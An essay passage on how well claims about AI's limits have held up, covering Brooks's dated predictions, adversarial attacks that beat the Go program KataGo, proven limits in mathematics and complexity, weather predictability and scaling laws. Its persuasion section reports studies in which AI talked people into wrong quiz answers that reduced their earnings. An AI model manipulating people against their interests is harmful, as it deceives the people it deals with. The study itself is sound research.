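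Nearly all of these forecasts concern the date of human-level AI, so they provide little evidence about the limits of narrow systems. Someone who predicted general AI far too early could still have been far too pessimistic about Go. The closest thing to a test for narrow AI in Muehlhauser's review is the boom of the early 1980s, which was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules in one field. Some worked well. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But enthusiasts had also talked of a system that could diagnose better than any doctor, and none of the expert systems of the time could.

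### Which predictions people remember

When a machine does something experts said it couldn't, people retell the story, but they have no reason to bring up a claimed limit that has held. So the claims people remember are probably not a fair sample of the claims experts made.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective memory could distort the record. Suppose that experts made 40 claims about AI's limits, of which 25 (62.5%) have been broken and 15 still stand. If people remember 80% of the broken claims but only 20% of the standing ones, they will remember 20 broken claims and 3 standing ones, and the share of broken claims will appear to be 87% (20 out of 23).

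More generally, the odds that a remembered claim has been broken are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two memory rates, which is four in this example. Nobody knows the real rates, but with these ones, a history in which half the claims had been broken would look like one in which 80% had.

Selective memory also distorts the list of failed promises. Writers still repeat Minsky's disputed quotation, but fewer recall that in 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider reported an estimate that machines would need until 1980 to do much military problem-solving alone. He warned that the 15 years this left for people and computers to work as partners might be 10 or 500. Examples are as easy to find for the claim that AI always disappoints as for the reverse.

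### Lists made beforehand

The remedy is to use lists of predictions written before the outcomes were known. Brooks published one of the best, *My Dated Predictions*, on 1 January 2018. He gave dates for developments in driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score his predictions every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they are dated claims about limits.

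Digital Trends (2018) published a less careful list of six things that AI could not yet do. The article opens by claiming that sceptics who single out such tasks have nearly always been wrong, which is the impression that selective memory would produce. The table gives the main items from both lists and their status in late 2026.

| Claim made in 2017–18 | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
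| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Brooks | Very likely to hold |
| No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Brooks | Broken, unless remote human help disqualifies Waymo |
| No laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Brooks | Held |
| No laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house before 2025 | Brooks | Held, with no plausible demonstration by July 2026 |
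| No robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028 | Brooks | Holding |
| AI cannot perform a comic set that makes half an audience laugh | Digital Trends | Unclear; chatbots write passable jokes, but the test includes delivery |
| AI cannot write a good novel | Digital Trends | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| AI cannot devise strategy like a great lawyer or chief executive | Digital Trends | Disputed, with no agreed test |
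| AI cannot show human compassion | Digital Trends | No agreed test |
| A robot cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Digital Trends | Apparently still true |
| Robots cannot beat a human football team | Digital Trends | Still true |

The claims about robots have held up well. Brooks says that many readers in 2018 found his predictions very pessimistic, but that they were slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had hoped that the needs of ageing populations would push governments to fund the basic research behind care robots, but this did not happen.

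Claims about language and code have proved much less accurate. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving itself. AI systems now write and repair large programs. Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He says it arrived in 2023, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models. Apparently, a forecaster with four decades in the field could judge the pace of robotics quite well and still miss the main development in software.

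Brooks scores his own predictions, so his results should be read with some caution. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions in a 1999 book by Kurzweil. The volunteers rated the predictions as surprisingly good but found Kurzweil's own scoring very inaccurate. Luu, who graded several futurists in a blog post, gave Kurzweil a score of 7%. Since graders can differ that much about one forecaster, the wording of a prediction may matter as much as the forecaster's skill. Brooks's predictions are more specific than most. For example, anyone can check whether 50 cities have driverless taxis.

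### When a solved task stops counting

Scoring predictions is harder still when people change their minds about what a task was supposed to show. Many early AI researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. After Deep Blue won, chess looked more like a specialised calculation. Once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern observers call the AI effect.

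The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, may be a recent example. For decades it was the most famous benchmark in AI. Brooks observed that the press barely mentioned the test when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 with abilities that went far past the old comparisons. Brooks sees this as a sign that the press has matured. A critic might reply that people dropped the test just as a machine was about to pass it.

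The AI effect makes AI's record look worse than it is, because people stop counting its successes as intelligence. Someone who claims that machines will never do anything truly intelligent can maintain that claim after any number of successes by narrowing the meaning of "intelligent" each time. But it can be reasonable to change one's mind about what requires intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, showed that championship chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought.

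Definitions can also loosen, which makes the record look better. A "flying car" once meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, but Brooks points out that companies now use the phrase for electric helicopters without wheels. "Driverless" now covers cars that call on remote staff. Brooks has a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the promised thing but differ underneath. The category is fair if the original promise excluded human help, but it also lets a forecaster avoid admitting a miss. The safest approach is to fix the task and the test in advance and score only those.

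### Champion programs that beginners' tactics can beat

Even a clear test may miss something important. By any ordinary measure, AI overcame the barrier in Go in 2016, and later programs became stronger still. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) examines whether KataGo, one of the strongest, had weaknesses that ordinary games did not reveal.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

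The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

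This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

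KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program when KataGo examined 4,000 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A May 2024 version of KataGo, which had practised much more from ring positions, still lost 56% of games to a new ring attack while examining 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

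*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs did better, cutting an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the earlier defences also did well against existing attacks but failed against newly trained ones.

These results count against a claim that people may read into AlphaGo's victory, that a program which beats every professional has no weakness a beginner could learn to exploit. People may assume this because a person who played that well would not fall for the ring attack. The results do not restore the old claim that machines cannot play Go at the top level. Waymo's trouble with dark traffic lights is a milder case of a system that does well on average but badly in an unusual situation. It would be rash to claim a new limit on AI from these failures, though, because Wang and colleagues found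 that practice against the attack made KataGo harder to exploit, and thought it plausible that much more practice would make exploitation impractical.

### What is left of the induction

Laplace's rule gave a probability of 9/10 that the next limit claim would fail after eight failures in eight. We can now allow for selective memory. Let p again be the true share of claims that fail. With the invented memory rates of 80% and 20%, the chance that a remembered claim is a failed one is

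0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) = 4p / (1 + 3p).

This is higher than p, so eight remembered failures are weaker evidence than eight failures in a fair sample. If we use this expression instead of p to calculate how likely the eight failures were, and change nothing else, the probability that the next claim fails drops from 90% to about 79%. If the eight claims amount to only three independent events, it is about 69%. If people never remembered claims that still stand, the list would contain only failures whatever the value of p, and the probability would return to the 50% that the calculation started from.

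After these corrections, the induction still supports the same conclusion, but too weakly to be relied on alone. The histories of translation and Go suggested a better reason to distrust "never" claims, which is that critics of today's methods cannot examine future ones. This reason does not depend on how many failures anyone remembers. It applies most clearly to tasks that a computer can practise and score by itself, such as board games and formal proofs, because new methods can improve quickly on them.

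Claims that AI will not do something within ten years deserve more trust, at least for machines that have to work in homes and streets. Most of Brooks's claims of this kind have held, while the dates optimists gave for the same technologies have passed without the predictions coming true. Someone deciding in 2016 whether to train as a radiologist needed to know about the next decade or two, and the sceptics of the time were better guides to that period.

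## The view that some limits can be proved or measured beforehand

Some limits come from the task itself, so they apply to every method, including those not yet invented. Mathematicians can prove some of these limits, and statisticians can measure others. Whether such a limit helps forecast AI depends on what the proof assumes or the measurement leaves out.

### Games with a known best result

Solving a game means proving what result each side can force from the start. Noughts and crosses is a draw with perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved the same for draughts (checkers in the United States), after running dozens of computers for most of 18 years. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof could skip nearly all of them. To show that a player can get at least a draw, it is enough to find one good reply to each move the opponent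 might make.

No future system, narrow or general, will beat a program that follows this proof. That prediction is about as firm as one about AI can be. Programs can still get better at beating people, who make mistakes. Several moves may keep the draw, and some of them are harder for a person to answer correctly, so two programs that never lose can differ in how often they beat people.

Chess and Go also have a best result, but nobody has proved what it is. Ratings show that people are far below perfect play, but they don't measure how far below it the strongest programs are. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives 2023 ratings of 3545 for Stockfish, the strongest chess program, and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. Under the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect 1/(1 + 10^(706/400)), or about 1.7%, of the points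 in a match between them.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the power to about 2.371. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that methods can approach. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that it can't be below 2, because every method has to produce n^2 numbers, and that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, though they had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the question to "a sense of how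 the world should be".

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^(9/4) is a billion and n^2 is 100 million, so the true limit is much stricter than the expected one. The proof also shows that matrices of every size from n = 2 upwards require at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million in this example.

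The proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress a network of small calculations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it also covers algorithms that nobody has thought of.

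Barriers that apply to only one method are much weaker. Quanta Magazine reported in 2021 that the approach behind decades of records had reached its limit, with the exponent still near 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 9/4 with a different method, based on multiplying polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an explicit construction with the same bound. Three other mathematicians showed that arguments of this kind could not get below 9/4. For a few weeks that looked just like the earlier barrier, and a cautious observer might have expected a third method to get past it too, but the November proof established that no method can.

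The result will change little in practice. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's October argument gives no matrix size at which the new method would be competitive. The theorem also concerns exact products of arbitrary matrices. A program that can accept an approximate answer, or whose matrices are mostly zeros, may need far fewer operations. So we can know this limit exactly without knowing how fast computers will multiply matrices in 2035.

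### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about puzzles in which each of many items must get one label from a fixed list. Each rule connects two items, and the label of one determines the label the other must have. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by picking an item, trying each label in turn, and following the rules from there.

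Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when nearly all, but not all, of the rules can hold together. With enough labels, it would be NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can. The same would be true of 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on. Aaronson writes that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. OpenAI's proof of October 2026 showed that she was right.

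The conjecture matters because it has implications for other problems, such as Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s guarantees at least 0.878 of the maximum number. As *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) recounts, the best unconditional result showed only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard. Nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a fraction between those two figures.

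The Unique Games result puts the limit at 0.878, and OpenAI also released a direct proof for Max-Cut. If the best division of a network has 1,000 links between the groups, the old algorithm guarantees a division with at least about 878. No fast algorithm can guarantee 900 out of every 1,000 on every network unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which few researchers believe.

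### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem about Max-Cut rules out only a better guarantee that holds for every network. A program could still find the best division of almost every network an engineer will meet, while doing badly on some contrived ones. Protein folding showed the same gap between worst and typical cases. Fast algorithms can also guarantee somewhat more than 0.878 when no point in the network has more than a fixed number of links, and *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) uses the hardness of Unique Games to bound that improvement.

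Some theorems about limits also rest on unproved assumptions. For years many computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a standard puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so clever methods could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. Researchers derived many other limits from it.

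In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The limits that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, though Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that they may still be true. The 0.878 limit for Max-Cut was also correctly deduced from an unproved conjecture, but that conjecture turned out to be true in October.

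Even so, the new algorithm made nobody's software faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Ordinary programs had already been solving many industrial puzzles of this type with millions of variables for years while the hypothesis still stood, because those puzzles are far from the worst case.

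### Irreducible error

Many AI systems predict something instead of calculating it, and here the limit usually comes from missing information. Let X be everything a system can see and p(X) the probability, given X, that the correct answer is yes. The best any system can do is to answer yes when p(X) is above one half and no when it is below. Its expected error rate is then

E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))],

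where E is the average over all the cases the system meets. This is the irreducible error for a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a system is tested on whether photographs contain a cat, and someone has flipped 10% of the answers in the key at random. A system that classifies every photograph correctly has an expected score of 90%. No system can have a higher expected score, because the photographs don't show which answers were flipped. A system that is right a fraction a of the time has an expected score of 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. A score of 86% therefore suggests that the system is right about 95% of the time, and a reader who didn't know about the flipped answers would underrate it.

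The limit applies to the expected score, and the score on a particular test can be higher. On 100 photographs, a perfect system would score 95 or more about 6% of the time, because the answer key would happen to contain few errors. If developers try many systems on the same small test and report the best score, a result above the limit becomes quite likely.

Researchers can estimate this kind of error before anyone builds a system. If two people label the same photographs and each makes a random mistake 10% of the time, they will agree on 82% of them: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. A researcher who observes 82% agreement can work backwards to the 10% error rate. The calculation assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently. If both tend to mistake foxes for cats, they will agree more often than they otherwise would, and the estimate will be too low.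 A system could also learn to repeat their mistake about foxes and so score above the supposed limit without recognising cats any better.

More basically, the error is irreducible only for the given information. Bar-Hillel's passage does not determine what "pen" means, but language models learned the missing facts from other texts, and AlphaFold 2 used the sequences of related proteins. In both cases the limit for the original information may have been real, but the systems got past it by using more information.

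### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has the best-known limit of this sort. Forecasters never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season's averages. For half a century, meteorologists put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

The figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. A constant doubling time doesn't by itself imply a final limit, because forecasters would gain another five days each time they halved the error in their starting measurements. Edward Lorenz argued for a final limit in 1969 on the grounds that smaller disturbances grow faster. If the first halving gains five days, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter,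 and so on, all the halvings together can't gain more than ten days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model trained on records of past weather. From each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how every number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and repeated the process, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer ones.

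The adjustments cut the error of a ten-day forecast by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the calculation with greater numerical precision and tuned the forecasts over 32 days. These forecasts met the usual standard for practical usefulness until about day 27 and still had detectable skill on day 33.

Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to fit the weather that followed, which a forecaster in 2020 could not have known. They acknowledge this, and say they have shown only that such starting states exist. Nobody yet knows how to find one in time for a real forecast.

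It is also unclear whether the adjustments brought the starting state closer to the real atmosphere or compensated for flaws in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, whose error fell by at most 21%, on day four. In Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave, the adjustments had helped both models about equally, so that case was misleading.

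A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), confirms that the question is difficult. When Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, its forecasts improved by a similar amount. They then allowed both kinds of adjustment, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This cut the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes to the starting state had more to do with the atmosphere and less with GraphCast.

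Another objection is that a model's weather may be predictable for longer than real weather, because small disturbances may die out in the model instead of spreading. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. The version of GraphCast in these experiments works on a grid of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, so it can't represent individual thunderstorms.

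These experiments don't show that anyone could forecast the weather a month ahead. But the two-week figure was an extrapolation from one primitive model, not a proof, and later physical models had already raised it to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Chaos may well limit weather forecasts, even though the figure people quoted for fifty years was too low.

### Forecasting politics and persuading people

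Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied the idea of irreducible error to human affairs in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the version on their site, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that these tasks involve a great deal of unavoidable error and that trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

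Unlike most of the claims about chess and Go, this one rests on the task itself. But nobody has measured the irreducible error in politics. A researcher can ask a second person to label a photograph, but can't rerun an election to see how often the result is the same. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that noise and chaos limit prediction, but points out that people may be far from those limits. An AI system can also read far more than a team of people can, so it may be able to reduce error that they can't.

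Even a real advantage would be hard to detect. Suppose the available information gives an event a 70% chance, and forecasters receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has one of 0.22. Chance accounts for nearly all of both penalties. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions like this one. A shorter tournament could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

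*AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a tournament that began in June 2025. Participants expected the leading AI to reach 40% of the level of the top human forecasters, but a system from the British start-up Mantic passed 80%. Because it still fell short of the top humans, the result did not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better read as a minimum than as their present level. A proper test would compare AI systems with teams of trained forecasters who use software, on several hundred geopolitical questions. Researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

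The evidence on persuasion is more recent and less favourable to the prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These opponents were trained, and the donations were actions rather than opinions. An unqualified prediction that AI would not out-persuade trained people would now be wrong.

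However, Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. A donation costs the donor money, but people who give to a charity usually want to help it, and few would say that doing so went against their interests. An experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2025 comes closer. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers, and an AI was better than human persuaders at talking them into wrong ones, which reduced their earnings. But those persuaders were ordinary people with a cash incentive, not trained professionals. Each study therefore tests half of the claim. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* counts the predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, I would be surprised if a test that pitted AI against trained professionals and also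 set the goal against people's interests came out differently, but nobody appears to have run one.

### Why most useful tasks have no known limit

We can know a limit beforehand if someone has fixed what counts as success and what the system can use. The rules of draughts and the definition of an exact matrix product fix both completely, and a labelled test fixes them well enough for a good estimate.

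People who want something done rarely fix what information can be used or how exact the answer must be. A doctor who can't tell from a blood test whether a patient has a disease can order a scan, which reduces the error that was irreducible with the blood test alone. A delivery company that can't compute the shortest route will accept one that is 1% longer. A limit on the original version of a task is of little use for predicting what AI will achieve if people can switch to an easier version that serves them equally well. Other tasks, such as writing a good novel, have no agreed measure on which to define a limit.

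Timothy Lee proposed a more general limit in a 2023 Understanding AI article. He argued that chess is unusual because more computing power always helps, whereas most tasks depend on knowledge. AI would therefore level off near human performance on many tasks, once it had learned what people know. In mathematics, AI has since gone beyond what people knew. Aaronson reports that OpenAI released 372 major new results in a single day in October 2026. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof without a physical experiment. Lee's argument is stronger where knowledge comes from slow physical trials, as when Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. But the need for trials limits how fast a system can improve, and doesn't show where the improvement will end.

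The limits that people can prove or measure apply to general AI as much as to narrow AI. A general system can't beat perfect play at draughts either, and its expected score against the key with flipped labels would also be at most 90%. Once a narrow system has reached such a limit, replacing it with a general one will help only if the general one has information that the narrow one lacked.

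## The view that trends show how far systems will get

Few tasks have a proven or measured limit, but many have a record of past scores. Some forecasters think such a record shows roughly where systems will be in a few years, even though nobody knows where progress will end. *The Fabled Fable 5*, a June 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, takes this view of general AI, arguing that the trends will probably roughly hold but that nobody can tell where along them AGI lies.

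### Chess ratings

Computer chess is the best early example. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of what became a standard AI textbook. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997.

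Getting the exact year right took some luck. MacHack's rating in 1967 was roughly 1,500 and Kasparov's in 1997 was about 2,800, so programs gained about 1,300 points in thirty years, or 43 a year. At that pace, an error of 100 points in comparing programs with people would move the predicted date by more than two years. Deep Blue also won narrowly, by 3½ games to 2½, and had lost to Kasparov the year before.

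But the trend was steady for a reason. Given how much computing each further move of look-ahead took and how much strength it added, a doubling of computer speed every two years works out to a gain of roughly 40 to 60 points a year.

A steady trend also supports predictions that something will not happen by a given date. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. His rating was about 2,300, so at a gain of 43 points a year, the programs of 1967 would have needed nearly two decades to catch him. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him in 1989. Levy (1997) compared experts' predictions about chess with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs examined per second and one from their yearly gain in strength.

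Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that most other attempts to forecast AI have not worked well, perhaps because those forecasts had much vaguer targets than a chess rating. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data on the same scale as their target. Their trend line gave a date when chess programs would overtake people but no upper limit, and the programs kept improving long after they had passed Kasparov.

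### How a scaling law works

The chess record mixes many programs that different people built in different ways. A scaling law comes from a more controlled comparison, in which researchers train similar models that differ in size, training data or computing power and fit a formula to the results.

For language models, the formula usually predicts the loss. A model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 1.94, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%.

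Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. The constant, 1.69, stays the same however large N and D become. It represents irreducible error, which remains because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word.

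Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would have a loss of about 1.81, half as far above the constant. Training it would take about 100 times as much computing power.

Such formulas can predict the next model very well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its 2023 technical report.

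Trends are less reliable for estimating the limit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a chart and refitted the same kind of formula. They estimated the limit at 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model like Chinchilla, the two formulas predict similar losses, 1.94 and 1.97, but the part that further scaling could remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. None of the models was close to the limit, so the data gave only a rough estimate of it.

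### A limit that was visible in advance

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the board can be any size, which makes it possible to vary the difficulty of the task as well as the size of the model.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing itself. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play one another in about 700 million games, and calculated ratings from the results. The best programs also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so every weaker program had a negative rating.

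For each board size, Jones then took the best rating that any program reached with a given amount of computing power. These ratings started out flat, at the level of random play, then climbed steadily and levelled off at zero. On the climb, the fitted rule was

R = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430n − 4,400,

where R is the rating, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and n is the width of the board. Ten times as much computing power therefore added about 500 points. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of their games.

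Setting R to zero gives the computing power needed for perfect play, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations on a 9×9 board. That took a little under three hours on one graphics card. With a tenth of that computing power, a program would be rated −510 and could expect to win about 5% of games against a perfect player. Each extra cell of board width multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11×11 board should take about fifty times as much as a 9×9 board.

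Jones also fitted the rule to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. So a researcher who had trained programs only on small boards, which require less computation, could have predicted how good a program for the 9×9 board would be with a given amount of computing power, and when adding more would stop helping.

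This was possible because Jones knew from MoHex what perfect play was, and could train programs to reach it on small boards with little computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved play by roughly the same amount until the programs were nearly perfect, so someone who had seen only the middle of the 9×9 curve would have had little reason to expect it to level off where it did.

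Jones warned that such smooth progress might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. But few useful tasks come in a range of sizes with a known best score. For example, nobody can train a system to perfection on a small version of translating novels and then predict how well a larger system will do the full task.

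### From predicted error to predicted abilities

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it will be able to do, which is what people usually want to know. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

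Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The model's score is then p^10. If p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its progress looked smooth. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

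That explains many of the jumps, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so users care about the score that jumps. In principle one could predict p and calculate the score from it, but a small error in p causes a large error in the score. If p turns out to be 0.93 instead of 0.90, the score is 48% instead of 35%.

Trends in smaller models predicted GPT-4's performance on some tasks but not others. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often it would solve a set of programming problems. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse the larger they were, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

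Later work found that such surprises are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss, and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggested one reason after training the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, a network either learned the skill or failed to, and larger networks were more likely to learn it. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the probability of success had changed gradually.

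The gap between loss and ability has since widened, because developers now do much of their work after a model has learned to predict text. In this second stage, called reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the first researchers to establish scaling laws for language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage but does not depend on the second.

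oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists some striking cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 and still scored 137 against o3's 149. A forecaster who had predicted all four losses perfectly would have put GPT-4.5 first.

### How human forecasters did

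People can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as new training methods, but they have not always allowed for enough.

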